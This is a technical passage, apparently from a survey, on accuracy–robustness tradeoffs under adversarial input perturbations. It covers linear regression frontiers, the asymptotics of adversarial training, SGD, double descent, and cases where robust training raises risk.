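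Exact frontiers are much harder to obtain for nonlinear predictors. A given perturbation changes a linear function's output by the same amount at every input, but a nonlinear function may be steep in some places and flat in others. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows that the formula for the worst-case loss then gives only an upper bound, with ‖θ‖ replaced by the function's maximum rate of change. The actual worst-case loss may be considerably lower than this bound.

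Mehrabi and colleagues approximated the frontier for one nonlinear class, two-layer neural networks with a random, fixed first layer. The inputs had ten features, the target was a random quadratic function, and the networks had between 250 and 1,000 hidden units. Wider networks had lower SR and lower AR, but the frontier did not get shorter, so the two risks still conflicted. The approximation holds only for small budgets, and networks that also train their first layer might behave differently.

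### An adversary that shifts the whole distribution

Mehrabi and colleagues also derived a frontier for linear regression. Their adversary has to keep only the root-mean-square size of its changes within ε. It can therefore save its effort on inputs that the predictor gets nearly right and spend it where the residual is already large. The best attack pushes each prediction in proportion to its residual, which multiplies every residual by the same factor, 1 + ε‖θ‖/√SR. Hence

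AR(θ) = (√SR(θ) + ε‖θ‖)²

When multiplied out, this formula differs from the earlier one only in the middle term, which no longer has the factor of 0.80. It also holds for any distribution of inputs and noise, because it no longer depends on the average absolute residual. In the worked example, the true coefficients now have an AR of 2.25 instead of 2.05. The lowest AR is 1.87, at a shrink factor of 0.42 and an SR of 1.33. The adversary is somewhat stronger when it can redistribute its budget, so minimizing AR requires more shrinkage.

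A more general result suggests that linear predictors suffice against this kind of adversary when the data are normal. *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation* (2019) treats a closely related problem, in which the adversary may shift a normal distribution by a limited amount. It proves that an affine estimator (a linear one plus a constant) has the lowest worst-case squared error of all estimators.

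Mehrabi and colleagues allow the features to be correlated and to have unequal variances. If Σ is their covariance matrix, the frontier consists of vectors of the form

θ = (Σ + γI)⁻¹ Σθ₀

possibly together with the zero vector. Statisticians know this formula from ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear function with a penalty on the squared length of its coefficients. Xing and colleagues proved that the most robust vector has the same form when the adversary faces a separate limit on each input.

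For uncorrelated features, the formula multiplies the coefficient of a feature with variance v by v/(v + γ), so the coefficients of low-variance features shrink the most. Such a feature needs a large coefficient to contribute much to the prediction, and a large coefficient lets the adversary change the prediction more with the same perturbation.

Suppose two features have variances 1 and 0.04 and true coefficients 1 and 5, so that each contributes equally to the signal. The noise variance is 1, and the adversary of Mehrabi and colleagues has a budget of 0.2. The most robust predictor lowers the first coefficient from 1 to 0.80 and the second from 5 to 0.67. Compared with the true coefficients, this reduces AR from 4.08 to 2.39 but raises SR from 1 to 1.79. The predictor loses most of the information in the second feature, much as the most robust classifier for two Gaussian classes relies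 less on a precise but weak signal.

Unequal variances also narrow the range in which noiseless regression has no tradeoff. If the whole signal comes from a feature with variance 0.04, the threshold that Xing and colleagues derived falls from 0.80 to 0.16.

Correlation does not affect the low-SR end of the frontier, where the true coefficients have an SR of σ² and an AR of (σ + ε‖θ₀‖)² whatever the covariance. Mehrabi and colleagues give an example with ten features whose correlation decays with the distance between them in a list. As the correlation grew, the low-AR end moved towards higher values of both risks and then back, so stronger correlation can make the best available robustness worse or better.

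### When a tradeoff is too small to matter

The same derivation works for other norms if we replace ‖θ‖ with the dual norm ‖θ‖⋆, which is the largest amount by which an input change of size 1 can move the prediction. For an ℓ∞ adversary, ‖θ‖⋆ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

The exact frontier is then hard to write down, so Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, approximate it to within a constant factor. They drop the middle term of AR and minimise SR(θ) + ε²‖θ‖⋆². Since 2ab ≤ a² + b², AR lies between this sum and 1.80 times it. The minimiser's AR is therefore at most 1.80 times the lowest possible.

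The excess SR of this minimiser gives what they call the free-lunch threshold. Someone who tolerates at least that much excess SR can have an AR within the constant factor of the lowest possible, and gains little from giving up more accuracy. Below the threshold, demanding more accuracy may reduce robustness.

In the worked example with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the minimiser has a shrink factor of 1/(1 + ε²) = 0.80, and the threshold is an excess SR of 0.04. The AR at that threshold is 1.85, only 5% above the minimum. But the unshrunk vector is only 16% above the minimum, so a guarantee to within a factor of 1.80 is of no use here. "No tradeoff" in the sense of Dohmatob and Scetbon is compatible with a frontier along which lowering AR always raises SR. Their thresholds are informative when accurate predictors have many times the AR of robust ones.

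Such differences can arise when many small coefficients add up. In one example, 22,000 independent features have variance 1 and true coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with no noise and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The coefficients add up to about 10.6, so the adversary can move every prediction by 1.06, and the true vector has an AR of 1.12. A predictor that keeps the first 20 coefficients and sets the rest to zero has an SR of 0.05 and an AR of about 0.31. The discarded coefficients contribute only 3% of the signal's variance but account for two thirds of the amount by which the adversary can move a prediction. Dohmatob and Scetbon proved that with more features and a suitably shrinking budget, the lowest AR tends to zero while the AR of the true vector does not, so the ratio between the two grows without limit.

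They found a sharp threshold for ℓ2 attacks when the features' variances fall off as a power of their rank. Let the k-th largest variance be proportional to k^(−β), with β above 1, and that feature's squared coefficient to k^(−a). If a is above 1, the length of the true coefficient vector stays bounded as the number of features grows, and the vector's AR is within a constant factor of the minimum. If a is 1 or less, the length grows without limit, and accurate predictors become vulnerable to attack.

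For instance, suppose all coefficients are equal (a = 0), the variances fall as 1/k², and there is no noise. The lowest AR is then of order ε, and a predictor can reach it with an excess SR of order ε. If the excess SR is limited to a smaller value u, the lowest AR rises to order ε²/u. With ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the lowest AR is about 0.01 when the excess SR is 0.01, but about 1 when the excess SR is 0.0001, which is no better than ignoring the input.

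*Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2024) applies this dividing line to kernel regression, a method that is linear in a large set of features computed from the input. It estimates from published measurements for one kernel that a is about 0.04 for MNIST and 0.16 for FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Both values are far below 1, so the theorem predicts an unavoidable tradeoff for these models. However, the calculation treats the computed features as normally distributed and lets the adversary change them directly. A real adversary changes pixels and may be unable to produce the most damaging combination of features.

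## The tradeoff that adversarial training reaches in linear regression

The frontier for linear regression assumes that the learner knows the true coefficients θ₀. Adversarial training has to estimate them from n examples with p features each, and the estimate can be far off even when n is large. Javanmard and colleagues derived formulas for both risks of this estimate as functions of the training budget ε_train, at a fixed test budget ε. The formulas are exact in the limit where n and p grow with the sample ratio n/p fixed.

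### From a random training set to five numbers

The first step is to remove the adversary from the training objective. The worst attack on a training example adds ε_train‖θ‖ to the absolute residual, just as it does on a fresh input. With rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ·θ, adversarial training therefore minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε_train‖θ‖)²

Multiplying out the square gives three terms for each example:

rᵢ² + 2ε_train‖θ‖·|rᵢ| + ε_train²‖θ‖²

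The first term is the ordinary squared error, the middle term penalises the absolute residuals, and the last is a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients. Penalising the absolute residuals tends to push many of them to exactly zero, so adversarial training can fit some examples perfectly while it shrinks the coefficients.

This objective still depends on X, the n × p matrix of the training set's random features. In the second step, Javanmard and colleagues treat the residuals as separate variables and tie them to θ with a vector of multipliers u, one per example. This gives a min-max problem in which X appears only in the product uᵀXz, where z = θ − θ₀ is the error in the coefficients.

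The third step uses the Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem, which Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues developed from an older inequality by Yehoram Gordon. It allows the replacement

uᵀXz → ‖z‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·z

where g and h are random vectors with n and p independent standard normal entries. With 2,000 examples and 1,000 features, 3,000 random numbers take the place of two million. For fixed u and z, the original product is a normal variable with standard deviation ‖u‖‖z‖, and so is each of the two new terms. The two problems have different solutions, but in the limit the solutions have the same length ‖z‖. The theorem requires normally distributed features and an objective that is convex in z and concave in u.

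In the new problem, one can find the best directions of u and z by hand, which leaves only their lengths to determine. Sums over thousands of random entries settle down to constants, so the randomness disappears as well. What remains is a min-max problem over five numbers:

- α, the distance between the trained coefficients and θ₀
- β, the length of u
- γ, the length of a second multiplier vector, which comes from the terms containing ‖θ‖
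- τ_g and τ_h, two auxiliary numbers that come from rewriting lengths as squares

The problem is convex in α and τ_g and concave in the other three, so a computer can solve it quickly, and the solution is unique. The two risks follow from it. With noise variance σ²,

SR = σ² + α²

‖θ‖ = β τ* √SR / (ε_train τ_g)

where τ* solves an equation in one unknown. Putting SR and ‖θ‖ into the formula for AR, with the test budget ε, gives the adversarial risk. The number τ* also determines the share of training examples that the model fits exactly, which is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within τ* of zero.

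To check the theory, Javanmard and colleagues minimised the adversarial training loss by gradient descent with p = 1,000, unit signal, unit noise and ε = 0.5. The resulting pairs of standard and adversarial risk lay close to the predicted curves for several values of n/p.

### Why the curve approaches the frontier

Javanmard and colleagues proved that adversarial training reaches the whole frontier as n/p, the ratio of examples to features, grows without limit. For every weight λ ≥ 0, there is a training budget at which the trained model's SR and AR converge to those of the frontier point for λ. A large n alone is not enough, since a million examples with half a million features give a ratio of only 2.

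With unlimited data, the training loss is the adversarial risk at budget ε_train. Both this loss and the weighted sum λ·SR + AR increase with the prediction error and with ‖θ‖, so minimising either one gives a vector whose error cannot fall unless ‖θ‖ grows. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, these vectors are the shrunken copies of θ₀. Training with ε_train = 0 returns θ₀ itself, training with ε_train = ε returns the most robust copy, and intermediate budgets return the copies in between.

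With unit signal, unit noise and a test budget of 0.5, someone who weights SR 1.7 times as heavily as AR would train with a budget of 0.23. Training with more than the test budget increases both risks, so the result is off the frontier. For example, raising ε_train from 0.5 to 0.75 increases SR from 1.23 to 1.65 and AR from 1.76 to 1.86.

The most important condition for this argument is that the training and test adversaries use the same norm. Training against ℓ∞ attacks penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, while the damage from an ℓ2 attack depends on their Euclidean length. The two penalties generally lead to different coefficient vectors, so changing ε_train need not trace the frontier.

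The argument also relies on linear predictors and on normally distributed data, for which SR determines the average absolute residual. With other distributions, two vectors of equal length and equal SR can have different adversarial risks. The argument still holds when features are correlated, because the vectors that trade error against length are then the ridge-regression solutions, which also make up the frontier.

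### What happens with limited data

The table gives SR followed by AR for the same example, calculated from the limiting equations. The test budget is 0.5 throughout. When n/p = 0.5 and the training budget is zero, infinitely many vectors fit the data, so the entry uses the shortest one.

| Sample ratio n/p | ε_train = 0 | ε_train = 0.25 | ε_train = 0.5 | ε_train = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 / 4.42 | 2.50 / 4.42 | 2.40 / 4.20 | 1.90 / 2.91 |
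| 2 | 2.00 / 4.10 | 1.53 / 2.87 | 1.42 / 2.31 | 1.70 / 1.97 |
| 10 | 1.11 / 2.28 | 1.12 / 1.98 | 1.25 / 1.84 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| unlimited | 1.00 / 2.05 | 1.05 / 1.84 | 1.23 / 1.76 | 2.00 / 2.00 |

With two examples per parameter, raising the training budget from 0 to 0.5 lowers both standard and adversarial risk. The tradeoff appears only at larger budgets, where adversarial risk keeps falling while standard risk rises. With ten examples per parameter, the tradeoff begins at a much smaller budget, and with unlimited data it begins as soon as the budget rises above 0.

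Adversarial training shrinks the coefficients, which adds a systematic error but reduces the random error that comes from a small sample, so it can lower SR. At n/p = 2, standard training has an excess SR of 1.00, all of it random. Training with ε_train = 0.5 cuts the random part to 0.26 and adds a systematic part of 0.17, so SR falls. At n/p = 10, the random part is only 0.11 under standard training. The same ε_train cuts it to 0.04 but adds a systematic part of 0.21, so SR rises.

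Javanmard and colleagues proved that when n exceeds p and the labels are noisy, a small enough training budget always lowers SR. Writing κ for n/p, their formula for the example is approximately

SR ≈ κ/(κ − 1) − 1.6 · κ/(κ − 1)² · ε_train

The second term is the gain from a small training budget. Its slope is 3.2 at κ = 2, 0.2 at κ = 10 and 0.016 at κ = 100, so the gain quickly becomes negligible as κ grows. The range of helpful budgets also shrinks. At κ = 10, Javanmard and colleagues say the harm starts at a training budget of about 0.15. For large κ, adversarial training has a higher SR than standard training once ε_train exceeds roughly 2.5/κ, which is 0.25 at κ = 10 and 0.025 at κ = 100.

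With fewer than one training example per parameter, adversarial training also lowers SR, but a small budget may have almost no effect. At n/p = 0.5 and ε_train = 0.25, the model still fits 99.8% of the training examples exactly and hardly differs from the shortest exact fit. Closer to n = p, the exact fit is much more sensitive to noise, and a modest budget greatly lowers SR.

The table also shows that the test budget can be a poor training budget. At n/p = 2, training with the test budget of 0.5 gives an AR of 2.31, worse than the 2.00 from always predicting zero. The training budget that minimises AR is about 1, twice the test budget, and its AR of 1.97 is only slightly better than predicting zero.

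A small sample requires a larger budget because noise makes the features look more predictive than they are. Adversarial training returns the zero vector once ε_train times the average |yᵢ| exceeds the length of the average of yᵢxᵢ. In the example, the squared length of that average is 1 + 2p/n, where the 2p/n term comes from sampling noise. The threshold for ε_train is therefore 0.89 with unlimited data, 0.97 at n/p = 10, 1.25 at n/p = 2 and 1.98 at n/p = 0.5.

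The distance to the frontier shrinks roughly in proportion to p/n. With ε_train = 0.5, AR exceeds its lowest possible value by 0.083 at n/p = 10 and by 0.008 at n/p = 100. The distance is larger when ε_train is smaller. At n/p = 10 and ε_train = 0.25, AR is 1.98, while the frontier AR at the same SR is 1.78.

### Double descent

In double descent, a model's test error typically falls as its number of parameters grows, then rises to a peak where the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. This point is called the interpolation threshold. Near it, only one or a few parameter settings fit the data, and those settings need extreme values to match the noise. A larger model has many exact fits, and training can pick one with moderate values.

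In this regression problem every feature carries signal, so standard risk (SR) does not fall initially as p/n increases. Under standard training, SR is 2.00 at p/n = 0.5, grows without limit as p approaches n, and falls to 2.08 at p/n = 4. SR is lowest when there are more examples than parameters (p < n).

Javanmard and colleagues found that the peak in SR remains under adversarial training but moves towards larger models as the training budget grows. In the example with ε_train = 0.5, SR rises from 1.42 at p/n = 0.5 to 1.88 at p/n = 1, peaks at about 2.5 near p/n = 1.7, and falls to 2.08 at p/n = 4. The peak moves because the shrinkage means that a larger model is needed to fit the training examples exactly. At p = n, standard training fits every example exactly, but adversarial training with this budget fits only 27% of them. At p = 2n, it fits 87%.

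*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) analyses the same limit for linear classifiers with two classes and an ℓ∞ adversary. The threshold here is the largest sample ratio at which a linear classifier can separate the training points after the adversary perturbs them. A larger training budget lowers this threshold because separation then requires more parameters per example. As in regression, small training budgets improve standard accuracy at moderate sample ratios above the threshold and reduce it at very large ones.

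Because of double descent, adding data can raise a fixed model's SR. With ε_train = 0.5, SR rises from 2.08 to about 2.5 as n/p increases from 0.25 to about 0.6. Min and colleagues found something similar for linear classifiers with a linear loss. Each additional example lowers the robust classifier's standard loss if the adversary is weak, but with a stronger adversary the loss can show double descent as the number of examples grows.

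### What this implies for the experiments on training-set size

Javanmard and colleagues note that their theory agrees with the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training helped on small training sets and hurt on large ones. In the table, a training budget of 0.5 lowers SR by 0.10 at n/p = 0.5 and by 0.58 at n/p = 2, but raises it by 0.14 at n/p = 10 and by 0.23 with unlimited data.

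If the labels have no noise, however, the same equations produce the opposite trend, which Raghunathan and her co-authors saw on CIFAR-10. Standard training then recovers θ₀ exactly as soon as n exceeds p. With ε_train = 0.6, adversarial training still has an SR of about 0.02 at n/p = 2, but it recovers θ₀ exactly at n/p = 4. The harm disappears because 0.6 is below 0.80, the budget up to which noiseless regression has no fundamental conflict, as Xing and colleagues showed. So more data can increase or remove the harm from adversarial training in this model, depending on the label noise.

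The sample ratio does not carry over directly to neural networks. Image classifiers usually have many more parameters than training images. When n/p is below 1, linear regression predicts that adversarial training lowers SR or leaves it nearly unchanged, but adversarial training reduced standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.9 points. One likely reason is that the regression problem assumes uncorrelated features with equal variance, which rules out the mechanism Raghunathan and colleagues identified, in which robust training moves errors into directions where the inputs vary a lot. The theory is therefore good evidence that shrinkage can help with small samples, but it only weakly supports conclusions about why large networks lose accuracy.

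### What stochastic gradient descent adds

The curves of Javanmard and colleagues describe the exact minimum of the training loss. Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters after each example or small batch. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives the exact course of SGD on the same regression loss. Each step uses a new example, so data is unlimited and any remaining distance to the frontier is an optimisation error.

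In high dimensions, the random path of SGD stays close to a deterministic curve that one can compute from differential equations. On average, each step moves the coefficients as a step of ridge regression would, with a penalty that changes during training. Let q be the ratio of ‖θ‖ to √SR. The penalty is

(ε_train² + √(2/π) · ε_train/q) / (1 + √(2/π) · ε_train · q)

When the coefficients are small compared with the error, q is small and the penalty is large. As the fit improves, q grows, the penalty falls and the effective learning rate rises. The formula matches the one for the shrinkage γ at the low-AR end of the frontier, with q in place of 1/A. Sabelli also proved that SGD on ridge regression with this changing penalty and learning rate follows the same path to within order ε_train² over a fixed training time.

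In noiseless standard regression, any constant learning rate below a known limit brings the coefficients closer to the truth at every step. The residuals vanish at the optimum, and so do the updates. The updates generally don't vanish at the optimum for adversarial risk, because individual examples push the coefficients in different directions. Sabelli showed that no constant learning rate therefore guarantees steady progress towards the robust optimum. Close enough to that optimum, the random part of each step outweighs the progress.

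With a constant learning rate, SGD therefore ends up fluctuating around some vector. If q converges, this vector is the ridge-regression solution for the final penalty. Sabelli assumes that q converges and supports the assumption with simulations. The final penalty depends on the learning rate, because the fluctuations make θ longer, which raises q and lowers the penalty.

The limiting equations give the following values for the example with unit signal, unit label noise and both budgets set to 0.5. The learning rate here is the step size multiplied by the number of features.

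| Learning rate | Final penalty | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.44 | 2.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| approaching 0 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

With a learning rate of 0.5, SGD has slightly higher standard and adversarial risk, even with unlimited data, than the exact minimum on a training set with two examples per parameter. With a learning rate of 0.1, it does about as well as the exact minimum with ten examples per parameter. Sabelli recovers the robust optimum as the learning rate approaches zero, so SGD can achieve the convergence in Javanmard and colleagues' theorem if its steps get smaller over time.

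The fluctuations cause nearly all of the damage. At a learning rate of 0.5, the vector around which SGD fluctuates has an SR of 1.16 and an AR of 1.77 and lies on the frontier, though not at its low-AR end. Averaging the coefficients over many late steps would give a vector close to this one.

Two idealised schedules show how the steps should shrink. The Polyak step size brings the coefficients as close as possible to the robust optimum at each step, and it falls to zero at the optimum. Exact line search lowers AR as much as possible at each step. The two perform similarly when the features have nearly equal variances, but line search can take much smaller steps and progress more slowly when the variances differ greatly. A large adversarial budget narrows this gap between the schedules because the ridge penalty makes the curvature more even across directions. Both schedules require knowledge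 that a learner does not have, such as the true coefficients.

In practice, networks see each training image many times, so estimation and optimisation errors occur together, which this theory does not cover. The theory does show that an experimenter could mistake an optimisation error for a fundamental conflict. In the example, standard training with exact minimisation and unlimited data has an SR of 1.00, and adversarial training by SGD with a learning rate of 0.5 has an SR of 1.44. Of this 0.44 increase, 0.23 comes from moving to the low-AR end of the frontier and 0.21 comes from the learning rate, which also raises AR by 0.61.

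## Cases in which adversarial training falls short of the best tradeoff

In linear regression with uncorrelated features of equal variance, adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks reaches the whole frontier once there are enough examples per parameter. Bahmani gives a more general condition for reaching the low-AR end. If the average worst-case loss on the training examples is close to the true AR for every predictor in the class at once, adversarial training with ε_train = ε produces a predictor whose AR is close to the lowest in the class. The excess typically shrinks like 1/√n.

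If a large excess remains, either this condition fails or the method minimises something other than adversarial risk. The condition also does not limit standard risk, which may be high even where adversarial risk is lowest.

### Too many parameters for the data

The condition is most likely to fail when the class is very rich compared with the sample. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, studied this in two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer. The number of trained parameters in these networks is the width N, which can grow while the number of input features stays the same, whereas linear regression always has as many parameters as input features.

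The label is a linear function of d input features plus noise, and the coefficient vector has length 1. Hassani and Javanmard derived the exact adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks in the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion. Simulations with 100 features and 300 examples matched their formulas closely.

Without an adversary, the risk peaks at N = n and is lowest at infinite width. An adversary changes this:

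- With three examples per input feature, no label noise and budgets up to 0.5, AR is lowest at a finite width above n and rises beyond it. With a noise variance of 0.5, the same happens for budgets up to 0.05.
- In one setting with ε = 0.1 and at least ten examples per input feature, AR is lowest with fewer parameters than examples. In another, with 100 or 1,000 examples per feature, AR rises with width over the whole range they plotted.
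- With three examples per input feature and budgets of 1 or more, AR first rises with width and later falls, but it never drops below the AR of always predicting zero.

At ε = 1 without label noise, even the best linear predictor has an adversarial risk only 10% below that of always predicting zero, so the last result is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it may seem.

An earlier result shows that, for data spread evenly in many dimensions, a network that fits n training examples exactly must have a slope of at least order √(nd/N) somewhere. With d = 100, this bound is of order 10 when N = n and of order 1 when N = 100n, so only a very wide network can fit the data exactly and still be smooth. Hassani and Javanmard argue, however, that a robust predictor does not have to fit the data exactly. A narrow network may miss many training labels and still have a gentle slope everywhere.

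Greater width lowered both standard and adversarial risk in the experiments of Mehrabi and colleagues. They used 500,000 samples, or at least 500 per parameter, so estimation error was small and extra width mainly reduced approximation error. With few samples per parameter, the estimation error added by extra width can outweigh that benefit.

The comparison is not a clean test, though, because Mehrabi and colleagues used a quadratic target, where a wide network has more to gain than with a linear one, and their adversary shifted the whole distribution. Bahmani's condition still supports the same conclusion, because it becomes easier to satisfy as n grows with the class fixed. More data should therefore remove the harm if the width doesn't grow with it.

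### Fitting the training set exactly

A wide model can interpolate, meaning that it fits every training example exactly, and this can hurt robustness even when the labels are noiseless. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) showed this for linear regression with fewer examples than features in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. Their ℓ2 adversary may only make changes that preserve the true function's value, so the true coefficient vector has an SR and an AR of zero, and the frontier is a single point.

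They compared the shortest vector that fits the examples exactly with ridge regression, and trained both without perturbations. Ordinary adversarial training would have blurred the comparison, because in regression it already acts much like a ridge penalty. With four features per example, a true vector of length 1 and ε = 0.4, their formulas give these values:

| Predictor | Squared error along the true direction | Squared length in other directions | SR | AR |
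|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest exact fit | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge, penalty 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Always zero | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SR is the sum of the two error columns. The adversary can exploit only the coefficients in wrong directions, so these count for more in AR. A ridge penalty reduces them quickly but increases the error along the true direction. The fit with the lowest SR therefore differs from the fit with the lowest AR, although the task itself has no conflict between the two. The gain from the penalty is modest here, and the penalised fit barely beats always predicting zero. More data helps much more, because the exact fit is the true vector once there are as many examples as features.

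The true vector also fits every training example exactly, so the harm comes from which exact fit the method picks, not from interpolation alone. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that earlier theory leaves open whether other interpolating methods could be more robust. It also cites local rules that interpolate and still achieve the best possible worst-case rate for standard risk.

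A rule that fits noisy training labels exactly can average over neighbouring examples almost everywhere and jump to the observed label only at the training inputs. These narrow spikes barely affect SR, since a fresh input rarely lands on one. But an adversary can move an input onto any spike within distance ε. More data puts more spikes within reach, and the adversary can choose the worst, so AR gets worse unless the rule stops fitting the noise.

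### What exact analyses of classification add

Mehrabi and colleagues note that Adel Javanmard and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi extended the exact analysis of adversarial training from regression to classification with two Gaussian classes, as did Taheri and colleagues separately.

If there are few enough training examples per feature, a linear classifier can get every one right under attack. Adversarial training then converges to the maximum-margin classifier for the perturbed examples, the one that puts the nearest of them as far as possible from the boundary. Regression does not allow this kind of perfect fit, because an attack raises the loss on every training example unless the coefficients are all zero.

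For ℓ2 attacks, the training budget then makes no difference as long as it is small enough to allow a perfect fit. The attack reduces every example's distance to the boundary by ε_train, whatever the boundary's direction, so training selects the same classifier at each of these budgets and the algorithmic curve is a single point. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the budget does matter because the reduction depends on how the classifier's weights are distributed.

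Donhauser and colleagues added a ridge penalty to this kind of analysis, for ℓ∞ attacks and labels that depend only on the sign of the first feature. In simulations with 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and ε = 0.1, training to convergence gave higher SR and AR than stopping early or using a ridge penalty. This is a failure of the method, since another setting improves both risks.

The proposed explanation is a conjecture supported by simulations. With so many features, the training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a classifier has to spread weight over many features to keep every example far from the boundary. An ℓ∞ adversary benefits from each of those weights. The true classifier uses one feature, and some examples lie very close to its boundary, so a method that maximises the smallest distance from an example to the boundary avoids it. A penalised classifier depends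 more on the average distance, which is large for the true classifier.

The harm remained when the researchers trained only on perturbations that cannot carry an input across the true boundary. Mislabelling therefore does not fully explain the harm, although a change of 0.1 carries about 8% of the inputs across the boundary and in effect mislabels them. Deliberately flipping some training labels even lowered the AR of the unpenalised classifier, because it made a perfect fit impossible. A well-chosen ridge penalty still gave a lower AR.

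### When robust training raises adversarial risk

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) finds that adversarial training can raise adversarial risk instead of lowering it when the sample is small and the attack targets the signal directly.

In one setting, the first feature is +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the other 999 features are noise with variance 1. The adversary can change only the first feature. With a budget of 4.5, it cannot flip that feature's sign, so a classifier that uses the sign alone never errs, with or without an attack.

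The learner has 50 examples and finds the maximum-margin classifier. With so few examples, some combination of the noise features also separates the two classes in the training set, at a distance g of about √(999/50), or 4.5. The maximum-margin classifier gives the first feature and this useless combination weights in the ratio

(6 − ε_train) : g

Adversarial training makes the first feature look weaker and leaves the noise features unchanged, so the classifier relies more on noise. On new inputs, its adversarial risk is about Φ(−(6 − ε_train)(6 − ε)/g), and setting ε = 0 gives its standard risk.

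| Training budget | SR | AR at ε = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically 0 | about 2% |
| 3 | below 0.01% | about 16% |
| 4.5 | about 2% | about 31% |

Clarysse and colleagues proved that AR always increases with the training budget in this model when there are fewer examples than noise features. In the regression example with two examples per parameter, by contrast, the best training budget was about twice the test budget. A larger budget in that example shrinks all coefficients, including those that reflect noise, whereas in this model it shrinks only the useful one.

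More data solves the problem. With more than about 2,000 examples, which is twice the number of noise features, no combination of noise features is likely to separate the training examples by class. Standard and adversarial training then both return the classifier that uses only the first feature.

Clarysse and colleagues saw the same pattern on images, with attacks that visibly hide part of the object. They covered parts of CIFAR-10 pictures with black 2-by-2-pixel squares, and in pictures of birds pasted onto random backgrounds, they blurred, darkened or brightened the birds. For the lighting attack, adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. With 20 images, adversarial training slightly reduced the number of predictions the attack changed, but the classifier made many more mistakes on unattacked images.

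Common fixes did not help in these small samples. On CIFAR-10, a more exact search for the worst mask during training raised the robust error, and early stopping did not remove the harm. This evidence does not directly apply to the usual ℓ∞ attacks on photographs, which do not visibly hide the object.

### When more data raises standard risk

More data can also make a robust learner less accurate on unchanged inputs. Min and colleagues proved this for the Gaussian task with a linear loss. In this setting, the robust learner ignores every feature whose training average is smaller than ε.

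As training examples are added, SR keeps falling if the budget is well below the features' true mean μ, but eventually rises if the budget is above μ. For example, if the noise is 20 times as large as μ and the budget ε is 1.1μ, SR falls until there are about 550 examples and then rises. At 550 examples, the share of features with the correct sign exceeds the share with the wrong sign by 45 percentage points. This difference falls to 31 points at 10,000 examples and 6 points at 100,000. With unlimited data, the learner discards every feature.

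Min and colleagues report double descent for budgets just below μ, but the proof in the February 2020 version of their paper contains a mistake that affects this case. It gives a negative weight to a feature whose average is positive but smaller than ε, although a weight of zero has a lower worst-case loss on the training data. With the correct weight, SR falls steadily for every budget below μ, so this model has no double descent. The harm at budgets above μ remains. Their simulations with the 0–1 loss do show a temporary rise in SR for budgets between 0.7 and 1, when a single feature has a mean and standard deviation of 1.

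They also constructed a task with the 0–1 loss in which every additional example hurts. In a version with 100 columns, each column has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a separate boundary in each column. Without data, it leaves every boundary at height zero and classifies all 200 points correctly. To protect a positive training example, the learner has to lower the boundary to more than ε below that point. If ε exceeds 2μ, the boundary ends up below the negative point in the same column, and the classifier mislabels that point. Ten examples in ten different columns therefore raise SR from 0 to 5%.

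Adversarial risk falls from 100% to 95% in exchange for higher standard risk. No classifier with the same standard risk can have lower adversarial risk, because the adversary can move each point onto its partner with the opposite label, as in the striped task of Zhang, Yu and colleagues. The learner is moving along the frontier of best tradeoffs, towards lower adversarial risk.

In the Gaussian task, when ε exceeds μ, discarding every feature gives the lowest possible adversarial risk. More data therefore brings adversarial training closer to a predictor that is useless on unchanged inputs. Lowering the standard risk requires training with a smaller ε and accepting a higher adversarial risk.

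### A mismatch between the method and the attack

Some methods fall short of the best tradeoff even with unlimited data, because they favour the wrong predictors for the attack. Dohmatob and Scetbon studied linear regression trained by ordinary gradient descent on unperturbed inputs, with all coefficients starting at zero. Stopping the training early keeps the coefficients small, much as a ridge penalty does.

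Against ℓ2 attacks, early stopping provably achieves an adversarial risk within a factor of 1.69 of the lowest possible, given a suitable stopping time. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best stopping time attains the minimum exactly. For other attacks, the adversarial risk can be arbitrarily bad at every stopping time.

In one version of the example, two independent features each have variance 1, their true coefficients are 0.1 and 1, and the labels have no noise. The adversary can change the first feature by up to 5 or the second by up to 0.05, or combine smaller changes to both.

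| Predictor | Coefficients | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best point on the gradient descent path | (0.1, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second feature only | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first feature supplies 1% of the signal's variance and nearly all of the vulnerability, so dropping it would barely raise the standard risk. But gradient descent learns both coefficients at the same relative rate, so its path contains only shrunken copies of the true vector. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks with any budget would return the same shrunken copies, so it would not help either. In more extreme versions of the example, the ratio between the two adversarial risks grows without limit.

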